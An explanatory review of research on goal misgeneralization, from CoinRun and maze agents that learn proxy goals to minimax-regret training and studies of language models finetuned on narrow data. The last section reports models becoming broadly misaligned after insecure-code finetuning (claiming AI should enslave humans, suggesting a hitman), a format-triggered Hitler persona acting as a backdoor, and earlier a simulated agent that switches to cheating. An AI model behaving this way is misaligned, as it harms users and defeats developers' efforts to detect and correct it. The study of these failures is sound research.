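CoinRun is a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle new levels. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A level ends when the agent hits an obstacle, takes the coin or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps.

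Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, with the screen image as input. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still competently reached the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues also changed the contrast of the image to give an example of a capability failure in the same game.

Langosco and colleagues show their success rates only in a graph, but the paper *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a replication. The agent took the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. This is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin, because a script that only ever moved or jumped to the right took it in 55.5%, as the coin is often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent gained the other 3.6 percentage points by dodging monsters and not getting stuck.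 In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent.

Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. When they made the coin invisible, the agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had mostly been hitting the coin by accident. Their recordings, *coinrun videos*, show the agent dodging monsters on the way to the end of the level and earning nothing before time runs out. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison. Their agents missed the coin less often than an agent blind to it would have, so the coin may still have influenced them slightly.

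The failure was easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions, and an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. The original 100,000 levels were very diverse, but the coin was always at the end.

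The exact goal the agents had learned is less clear, since running to the right and running to the wall look the same in an ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. The training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. So the actor and the critic had learned different proxies from the same reward, even though they shared the layers that process the image. Someone using the critic to predict what the agent would do at a permeable wall would have been wrong.

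### Mazes, keys and chests

In another game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they later placed it at random, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained mice with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. Mice trained with larger regions found the cheese more often in the test, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This proxy was more persistent than the one in CoinRun, since mice still used it after training on levels where the cheese was not in the corner.

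In a variant of the maze, the agent was rewarded during training for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which was placed at random so that its position gave no clue. In the test, the agent could choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. It had learned to follow colour more than shape. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, because the training reward fit collecting yellow things and collecting lines equally well.

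In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it was nearly always worth fetching another key. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. The proxy goal, collecting keys, is a means to the intended goal of opening chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned the proxy because keys came up more often than rewards did.

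### When a network counts as pursuing a goal

Showing that an agent is pursuing a different goal is harder than showing that it ignores a coin. The definition from Armstrong and colleagues requires only that some other reward function $R'$ exists whose best policy matches the agent's behaviour in both training and testing, while the best policy for the intended reward $R$ matches it only in training. Taken literally, this definition covers too much, because for any policy one can write a reward function that gives 1 for doing exactly what that policy does. Even an agent stuck in a corner would then count as skilfully pursuing the goal of being stuck there.

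The definition that Langosco and colleagues use, which compares an agent explanation of a trajectory with a device explanation, avoids this by giving each reward function a prior weight. A reward made to measure for one policy then counts for very little. They worked the comparison out for a 20-by-20 grid, where the candidate goals are the accessible cells and each cell has the same weight:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{g}\int_0^1 p_r(\tau \mid g)\,dr.$$

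Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate goals, and $p_r(\tau \mid g)$ is the probability of the path $\tau$ if the agent heads for cell $g$ but takes a random step with probability $r$. The integral averages over all values of $r$, so the formula allows for agents that make mistakes. The device probability $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ is a similar average over fixed rules that choose a move based on what is directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty cell.

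For a path that led straight to the place where the goal had been in training, the probability of the agent explanation was 0.9999. For a path that wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route, it was 0.067. When the agent explanation wins, Bayes' rule also gives a probability for each possible goal,

$$\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R),$$

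where $\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R)$ is the prior weight of $R$. The method can therefore estimate which wrong goal the agent is pursuing.

Langosco and colleagues generated these paths with scripts written to imitate the two kinds of failure, not with trained networks, so the calculation shows only that the definition handles clear cases. They acknowledge that useful priors are hard to choose and that the computation quickly becomes intractable as environments get larger. The result also depends on which rules count as devices. For example, the short rule "go right, and jump if something is in the way" would explain much of the CoinRun agent's behavior, including its passage through the wall.

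The maze result is better evidence of a goal. The algorithm that generated the mazes leaves only one route between any two points, so a mouse that reliably reaches the corner must often move away from it first. A mouse that only went up and right would get stuck in dead ends.

### A broader definition and a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues replace the probabilities with a looser test. They count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system performs that task well without further tuning. Its behaviour in training may be consistent with several goals. In goal misgeneralization, its behaviour in the new setting is consistent only with an unintended one, although the system is still capable of the intended task. The definition doesn't require priors, reinforcement learning or a goal stored in the network, and one of their examples is a language model that no one had trained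 for the task. But applying the definition requires judgement about what counts as a task. To rule out goals invented to fit the behaviour, Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task that the system performs nearly as well as possible.

Shah and colleagues' most striking example comes from a simulated 3D world with obstacles and coloured spheres. An agent earns a reward for visiting the spheres in the right order, which changes from game to game, and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner and remember the route. When they then paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in a very bad order, the agent still followed, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its input included its past rewards, so it could have noticed that the order was wrong.

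In another test, the agent's view was flipped upside down. The agent got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent, which would usually bring a total reward of about 0 or 1. In this game, the capability failure therefore reduced the agent's reward much less than skilled pursuit of the wrong goal did.

Other researchers built this agent to study how agents learn from others, not to produce misgeneralization, and one of them alerted Shah and colleagues to the problem. But Shah and colleagues deliberately set up many of their other examples, and they point out that such examples provide little information about how common the failure is.

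### Why the reward cannot choose between the goals

In CoinRun, a policy that heads for the coin and a policy that heads for the right-hand wall take the same path on every training level. If $V_{\text{train}}$ is the average reward in training, and $\pi_R$ and $\pi_{R'}$ are the best policies for the intended goal and the proxy, then

$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi_{R'}) \approx V_{\text{train}}(\pi_R).$$

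More training on the same levels would not determine which goal the agent learns, because reinforcement learning selects between policies only by reward, and both goals earn the same reward on those levels. A sine and its Taylor polynomial similarly fit the same data but diverge outside it. Whichever goal the agent learned, it would still have all the skill that training produced.

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and it must contain a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but not in the test. Both conditions are easy to meet, but they don't determine which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to be more likely to learn proxies that are simpler or that give more frequent feedback. The salience of the features and the order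 of training may also matter, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict the learned goal from an agent's training history.

Armstrong and colleagues tested a remedy that shows how little information is missing from the training levels. Their algorithm collected images from 50 test levels, without any rewards, and built two reward functions that both fitted the training levels, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on test levels with the chosen reward function, the agent took the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 65.4% when it aimed to maximize the average of the two. The algorithm is proprietary and needs access to the new environment beforehand, so the result is better evidence that the training levels left the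 goal ambiguous than that the remedy would work in general.

Agents can also learn the wrong goal when their training data partly distinguishes it from the intended one. In a gridworld that Shah and colleagues built, an agent is rewarded for eating apples and penalized when monsters catch it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained the agent on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were usually the better choice, and then let it play for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed and left apples uneaten. In training, it had been rewarded for eating apples and never for collecting shields, but a strong preference for shields had reduced its reward very little. Destroying the monsters then put it in an unfamiliar situation. Agents trained on 100-step games encountered worlds without monsters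 during training and behaved correctly.

### Training for the worst case instead of the average

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when situations that separate the intended goal from the proxy are present in training but rare. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall more than some amount $C$ short of the best possible return (total reward). In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal.

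Training usually draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximises the average return. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the optimum. Real training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops somewhere within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can produce the proxy policy.

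With $\alpha = 0.01$, for example, failing completely on every distinguishing level lowers the agent's score by at most one point in a hundred. If the agent later encounters only distinguishing levels with $C = 0.5$, the same policy loses more than half of the possible return. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but does not show whether training will find it.

The alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret. Regret on a level $\theta$ is the gap between the best possible return there and the return of the policy $\pi$, so the objective is

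$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\theta}\;\Big(\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\Big).$$

An adversary here is a program that looks for the level on which the current policy has the most regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese far from the corner, however rare they were in the original distribution. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it might meet later. The proof doesn't use the proxy, so the guarantee also covers capability failures on these levels.

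Maximising the worst-case return would not work as well as minimising the worst-case regret. Some mazes have no route to the cheese, so every policy gets zero there. The worst-case return is then zero whatever the agent does in other mazes, and the objective gives the agent no incentive to improve. The agent's regret in an unsolvable maze is also zero, because no policy could do better, so an adversary that maximises regret ignores such mazes.

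The guarantee holds only if the designers can train the agent on distinguishing levels, although they needn't know which levels those are or what the proxy is. The reward must also be correct on those levels, which is far from certain in unusual cases. The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything relevant about its level. Suppose two levels look identical but require opposite choices, so that no policy can bring its worst-case regret below 0.5. A policy can then have a regret of up to 0.5 on any other level, perhaps by pursuing a proxy, and still satisfy the objective.

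### What happened in the gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the objectives in three gridworlds, varying the share of levels that distinguished the goal from the proxy from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In the first gridworld, the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. Training on the average return led to goal misgeneralization unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, or about 1% in the dish task. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun would therefore not be enough in every environment.

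No practical method minimises worst-case regret exactly, so the experiments used two approximations. Level replay samples levels, estimates the regret on each, and trains the agent on a stored set of those with the highest estimates. The second method also makes small random edits to the stored levels to produce similar ones. With both methods, distinguishing levels usually appeared in training far more often than in the original distribution. In the task with the cheese in the corner, all versions prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of the levels in the original distribution were distinguishing, and some also prevented it when the share was lower.

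The clearest failure came from estimating regret, which requires knowing the best possible return. When a program solved each level exactly, the editing method generalized well in all three tasks, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000. A more realistic estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. With that estimate, the editing method did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training, which maximizes average return. The agent rarely scores well by luck in levels with few chests, so its highest return can be far below the best possible. The estimated regret is then small on the levels that would reveal the proxy. This bias hurt the editing method more than level replay, seemingly because the editing method is more flexible.

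The other cause of failure was the rarity of distinguishing levels. Level replay can only repeat levels it has already sampled, and in the main experiments the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. If the original distribution had no distinguishing levels, neither method had any to train on. In further experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could create them, and the editing method could then prevent goal misgeneralization even when the original share was zero. This still works only if the allowed edits include the right change. Moving the cheese is an obvious edit to include for a maze, but the designers of Alice's scheduler would have had to include something like a pandemic.

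## Predicting the learned goal from the training history

Even when two goals fit the reward equally well, the learning process may consistently favour one of them. If so, someone who knows an agent's training history could predict what it will pursue in a new environment. The 2026 study of goal generalisation in sequential reinforcement learning tested this with 298 agents, each trained on one goal or on two goals in turn.

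The agents moved through mazes on an 8-by-8 grid and earned a reward for reaching a coloured shape, such as a red cross. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object other than the goal. The goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). For the tests, the researchers added green and two more shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. They tested each agent on every pair and recorded how often it reached the first object, the second or neither. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, can't follow both colour and shape when the choice is between a blue cross and a red ring.

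To summarise an agent's choices, the researchers borrowed the Elo system that ranks chess players. Every object gets a score $V$, and the probability that the agent picks $A$ over $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}},$$

so a lead of 400 points means that the agent picks $A$ about 91% of the time. Reaching neither object counts as a competitor too, with a score of zero. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted the rest. The scores picked the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, leaving out near-ties. An agent's choices are thus consistent enough for one number per object to describe them well. That says nothing yet about predicting them from training, because the scores come from the agent's own behaviour.

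Most objects scored below zero, so agents often ignored things unlike their training goals. Agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more objects.

### Salient features and early goals

An agent trained on a red cross could learn to look for red objects or for crosses. A feature's salience is how strongly it shapes what the network learns in such a case. In these mazes, shape was generally more salient than colour, but not always. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the lowest average score of all the features, probably because the maze walls were black too.

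Early goals also persisted. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, learned to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue things and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. To check that this was general, the researchers compared agents whose training histories differed only in one feature of the first goal. Agents whose first goal had that feature valued it much more at the end of training.

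When the two goals shared a feature, the shared feature gained value and the new one gained less than it otherwise would have. An agent that had learned to pursue another red object before training on a red cross ended up valuing red more and crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because the first agent could already earn much of the reward by going to red things. In some such cases, the training curves did not show the usual drop in reward when the goal changed. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light later presented with the tone.

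### Latent policy gradients

The latent policy gradients method predicts an agent's preferences from only a description of its training. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten latent variables, $w$, and simulates how training would change them.

An object is a list $\phi$ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a one for "red", a one for "cross" and zeros elsewhere. Its value is

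$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where the salience matrix $S$ determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and how far learning about one feature spills over to others. If the maze contains one object, the predicted probability that the agent goes for it is

$$\Pi = \frac{e^{v}}{1 + e^{v}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator represents going for nothing, which has a value of zero. With two objects $a$ and $b$, the probability of choosing $a$ becomes $e^{v_a}/(1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b})$.

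To simulate a stage of training, the method adjusts $w$ in small steps that increase $\Pi + \tau h(\Pi)$ for the goal of that stage. Here $h$ is the entropy, which is largest when the agent is equally likely to go for the goal or not, and $\tau$ sets how much the entropy counts. Without that term, the value of the goal would grow forever. With it, and with no distractor in the maze, the gradient works out as

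$$(1 - \tau v)\,\Pi\,(1 - \Pi)\; S^{\top}\phi.$$

Everything in front of $S^{\top}\phi$ is a single number, so $w$ can only move along one line, and it stops when $v$ reaches $1/\tau$. All the settings of $w$ that give the goal this value form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a flat surface, and $S^{\top}\phi$ is perpendicular to it. So a stage of training that runs to convergence takes $w$ from its starting point $w_0$ to the nearest point on the hyperplane. This is a projection, and its formula is

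$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\; S^{\top}\phi.$$

A second stage starts where the first one ended and projects onto the hyperplane of the new goal. Because it takes the shortest route, it leaves alone whatever it has no need to change, which is why early goals persist in the model. (With a distractor, the gradient has an extra part that points away from the distractor's features, and this simple formula no longer holds.)

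The method still needs numbers for $S$, $\tau$ and the common starting value of the latent variables, 57 in all. An outer loop adjusts them to make the predicted choices match the observed ones, and the method uses the same 57 numbers for all 298 agents.

### A red cross, then a red ring

Suppose, as an idealised case, that every shape has salience 2, every colour has salience 1, features don't affect each other, all values start at zero and $1/\tau = 1$. The agent trains on a red cross first. The direction $S^{\top}\phi$ has a 2 for cross and a 1 for red, so its squared length is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. Raising the red cross's value from 0 to 1 therefore takes a step of $1/5 = 0.2$. The latent variable becomes $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ for cross and $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$ for red. Multiplying each by its salience again gives a value of $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ for cross and $1 \times 0.2 = 0.2$ for red. Because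 salience multiplies twice, a feature that is twice as salient gets four times the value.

Next the agent trains on a red ring. The ring already has a value of 0.2 because it is red, so training has to add only 0.8. The step is $0.8/5 = 0.16$. The value of ring rises by $0.16 \times 2^2 = 0.64$, and the value of red rises by $0.16 \times 1^2 = 0.16$, from 0.2 to 0.36. The second stage has no crosses, so the value of cross stays at 0.8.

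| | Cross | Ring | Red | Red cross | Red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the red cross | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| After further training on the red ring | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

The old goal still has a higher value than the one the agent has just trained on, 1.16 compared with 1.00, and ring has less value than the 0.8 it would have had without the first stage. But the lead is small. When the agent goes for one of the two goals, it would pick the red cross about 54% of the time.

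Real agents need not match these numbers. In the fitted matrix, the gap between shape and colour is smaller, and features do affect each other. If values again start from zero and $1/\tau$ is 1, the fitted matrix gives cross 0.67 and red 0.33 after training on a red cross. After training on a red diamond, it gives red 0.56 and diamond 0.44, which agrees with the observation that the agent trained this way mostly followed colour. After training on a red cross and then a red ring, red has the highest single-feature value at 0.65, followed by cross at 0.55 and ring at 0.35. The red cross still has a higher total than the red ring, at 1.20 compared with 1.00.

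### How good the predictions are

The researchers compared the full method with several altered versions. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted choice probabilities were from the observed ones, so lower is better. For the last column, they fitted each version only to agents with one training stage and then used it to predict the choice probabilities of agents with two.

| Version | Loss on all agents | Loss on two-stage agents |
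|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No spill-over, but includes combinations of features | 0.161 | 0.201 |
| No spill-over between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Ignores everything but the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The full method named the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs that weren't near-ties. Its loss hardly changed, at 0.153, when the researchers held out a quarter of the training histories and predicted those agents' choices. Some of the method's accuracy comes from predicting when an agent will reach neither object. When the researchers counted only the choice between the two objects, accuracy fell to 79.03%, which is still useful.

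Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, while ignoring the order of the stages makes them only slightly worse. In the idealised case, order matters only if the two goals share a feature, and even then not by much. An agent that trains on the red cross and the red ring together, starting from zero, ends with 0.67 for each shape and 0.33 for red. Training on the cross first and then the ring gives 0.80 for the cross, 0.64 for the ring and 0.36 for red. The trained agents showed clear order effects when the goals shared a feature and no strong ones when they didn't. For a rough forecast of what an agent will pursue, a list of everything it trained on is therefore nearly as good as a dated history. Order matters more in the harder test, where the method has to predict two-stage agents from single-stage ones.

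The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. This suits objects that the researchers built by combining colours and shapes, but it can't represent an agent that values red crosses but no other red objects or crosses. The lowest loss an additive model could reach, with separate feature values fitted directly to each agent's choices, was 0.125. Fitting a separate value for every object for each agent lowered the loss to 0.092. Adding combinations of features also improved on the version without spill-over, which suggests that the sum misses something even for these objects.

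All the evidence comes from small mazes, one convolutional architecture and one training algorithm, PPO, with at most two stages of training. The preference for shape may not carry over, since other research has found that convolutional networks tend to sort objects by shape. The researchers also trained each agent with only one random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. They argue that the many similar histories partly make up for this, which is reasonable for averages but doesn't show how closely a second agent with the same history would have agreed with the first.

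### Same training, different goals

In the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained on a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so it seemed to follow colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a weakness in that test. The game shrinks its picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the gem vanish only about 20% of the time but the line about half the time, so the agent often could not have chosen the line.

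They rebuilt the experiment with 5-by-5 mazes, pure colours and objects that stayed visible, which cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 minutes and let them train over 1,000 agents. The first batch of 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. These agents differed only in their seed, which determined both the initial weights and the training levels. Most of them still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, although several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many of the same agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most could still find their way through the maze.

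In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's explanation, an agent's choice between a green line and a yellow gem depends on which colour channel it uses, and has little to do with shape or colour as people understand them. A network receives an image as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a high value in both red and green. Either channel is therefore enough to find the yellow line perfectly in training, so which one an agent relies on is arbitrary. In the green channel, a green line looks just like the yellow line from training. In the red channel, a pure green line doesn't appear on a black background, but the yellow gem does. An observer who saw an agent choose the green line over the yellow gem might conclude that it had learned the concept of a line, when it had perhaps only learned to look for green.

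To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and let them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly. An agent's preference for the green line over the red one explained 56% of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line. That is decent support, but it leaves much unexplained. Agents trained on a pure red line had only one grid to use, so they should all have behaved alike. But when faced with a yellow line and a red gem, they too split about evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they don't know why.

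Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when both objects were lines of a single pure colour. So whether an agent lacks capability or skilfully pursues a different goal can depend on the seed. In a study with one agent per training history, such an outlier would look like an effect of the history.

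Latent policy gradients give one prediction per training history, so if two agents with the same history pursue different goals, the method must be wrong about at least one of them. Some of its remaining error may come from such chance differences, but with one seed per agent there is no way to tell how much. A single agent may also not have one fixed preference, which a score averaged over many mazes would hide. Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that their choice between them was "often inexplicable". They tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues.

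### How an early lead becomes permanent

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows how small early differences can grow even when the reward is indifferent to them. The model, from a group that studies how a language model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, has an agent that chooses among three actions. The probabilities come from a softmax over the actions' scores. Following the gradient of the average reward changes the score of action $i$ in proportion to

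$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar{r}),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of the action, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar{r}$ the current average reward. Suppose two actions earn 1 and the third earns 0, and the agent starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The average reward is 0.3, so the two good actions get updates of $0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.14$ and $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$. They are equally good, but the one the agent already favours gains twice as much. Geodesic proves that the ratio between their probabilities keeps growing for as long as training continues, if the updates follow the exact gradient.

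Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts. If the two good actions start out equally likely, one of them usually comes up more often in early batches by chance, and the same feedback then enlarges its lead. In the simulations, identical starting points led to very different final policies. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this variation.

The same mathematics applies when the alternatives are motives that lead to identical behaviour in training. Geodesic ran simulations of agents that started with different mixtures of an "aligned" motive and a "misaligned" one that fails the task only outside the training distribution. The agents' progress in training was indistinguishable, but only the agent that had started with more of the aligned motive did well outside that distribution.

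An early lead is permanent only if the rewards are equal. In another simulation, an honest way of doing a task worked 80% of the time and a cheat always worked. An agent that started out rarely trying the cheat learned the honest way first, then switched to cheating after enough further training. The three-action model is far simpler than any network, and Geodesic says it doesn't prove that language models behave like this.

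There is some evidence that they do, at least in part. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same product of frequency and advantage to predict how a language model's behaviours change during reinforcement learning. This product gave better predictions than a behaviour's initial frequency alone. The report compares predicted and actual reward gains across 318 training runs, using a learning constant fitted to only one of them. A behaviour can spread in this way without causing the reward. In a small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait that played no part in the reward became more common when it tended to accompany good actions, and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. The trait couldn't spread if none of the available actions showed it.

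Chance matters for language models too, though how much is unclear. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained 60 copies of a small model on the same prompts in the same order, with each copy grading its own answers. All 60 ended up somewhat different. One became a party loyalist, and another gave itself top marks for announcing that its draft was done. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and a model that sets its own reward has far more room to drift than one with a fixed task.

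A model's present behaviour also does not always show which part of its history will matter next. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varied the last data that language models saw before they learned to follow instructions. The resulting models matched on the usual checks of instruction following, refusal and capability, but responded differently to an identical further round of training.

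## What language models carry over from narrow training

A language model that acts as an agent is a learned policy too. It observes the text so far, called the context, and acts by writing more text, which may be an answer to a user or a command for a computer to run. If $c_t$ is the context at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the model writes and $o_t$ is what comes back, then

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_t).$$

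A language model operates in a closed loop, because everything it writes becomes part of its later input. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which resembles planning, but the same learned policy produces both the reasoning and the actions.

A language model's training support is much harder to state than a maze agent's. The maze agent's designers know exactly where the cheese was during training, but a language model is trained on a vast collection of text, finetuning examples and often many reinforcement learning environments, and developers rarely publish all of this. Checking whether the exact prompt appeared in training doesn't help much either. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different hundred-token prompts, so nearly every long prompt is new, although most consist of familiar parts.

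Researchers can partly avoid this problem by adding a final, narrow round of finetuning themselves. They then know what that round contained and can measure how it changes the model's behavior on other tasks.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-out tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband.

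The researchers call this emergent misalignment. To measure it, they asked the models eight open-ended questions many times, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers, while the finetuned version gave them about 20% of the time. The same finetuning led to a rate of about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. It affected weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini much less.

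Three control experiments narrow down the cause. Models finetuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code does not cause the misalignment by itself. Models finetuned to comply with harmful requests did so, but showed no comparable change elsewhere. (The insecure-code models were misaligned elsewhere but usually still refused openly harmful requests.) Models finetuned on the same insecure code also seemed not to become misaligned when the users in the training data had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content.

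Finetuning can cause this misalignment even when the training data contains no code. Another dataset trained GPT-4o only to continue lists of numbers. The example continuations came from a model instructed to be evil, and often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The researchers removed those instructions before finetuning, but GPT-4o still became misaligned, most strongly when the format of a question resembled the training data. The effect also appeared in a raw text predictor that had not been trained to be an assistant.

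Some of the same researchers wrote *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), whose data Dubiński, Betley and colleagues reuse in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). The data mix about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as the harmless answer that Wagner is a favourite composer. All 90 questions also ask for an unusual answer format. After finetuning, GPT-4.1 normally identified as ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a question asked for that format, it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

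### Misalignment that needs a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the usual remedies for emergent misalignment remove it or only make it harder to find. To test one remedy, diluting the bad data, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the eight questions again. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they told the model to write its answer as a Python string, as if filling in a piece of code, the rate was 25.0%. It was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. For GPT-4.1, the rates with the coding format were 43.3% and 31.2% for the same two mixtures.

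The share of insecure code needed in the training data to produce emergent misalignment evidently depends on how the model is prompted. Earlier work had suggested a minimum of 75%.

The cue can also be a topic. In one training set of recipes, the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients and the others were normal. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to a user who felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was on a fishing trip.

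Another remedy, training on good data afterwards, worked considerably better. After 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, the rate for GPT-4o was close to zero on ordinary questions and 0.41% with the coding format.

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour expected, in the hope that the model will behave badly only when it gets that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without the instruction, most of the inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the instruction, the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. They also did so at a substantial rate when instructed *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

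Copies that differed only in their random seed behaved very differently. Under a harmless instruction to be funny when roleplaying, some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under instructions very close to the original.

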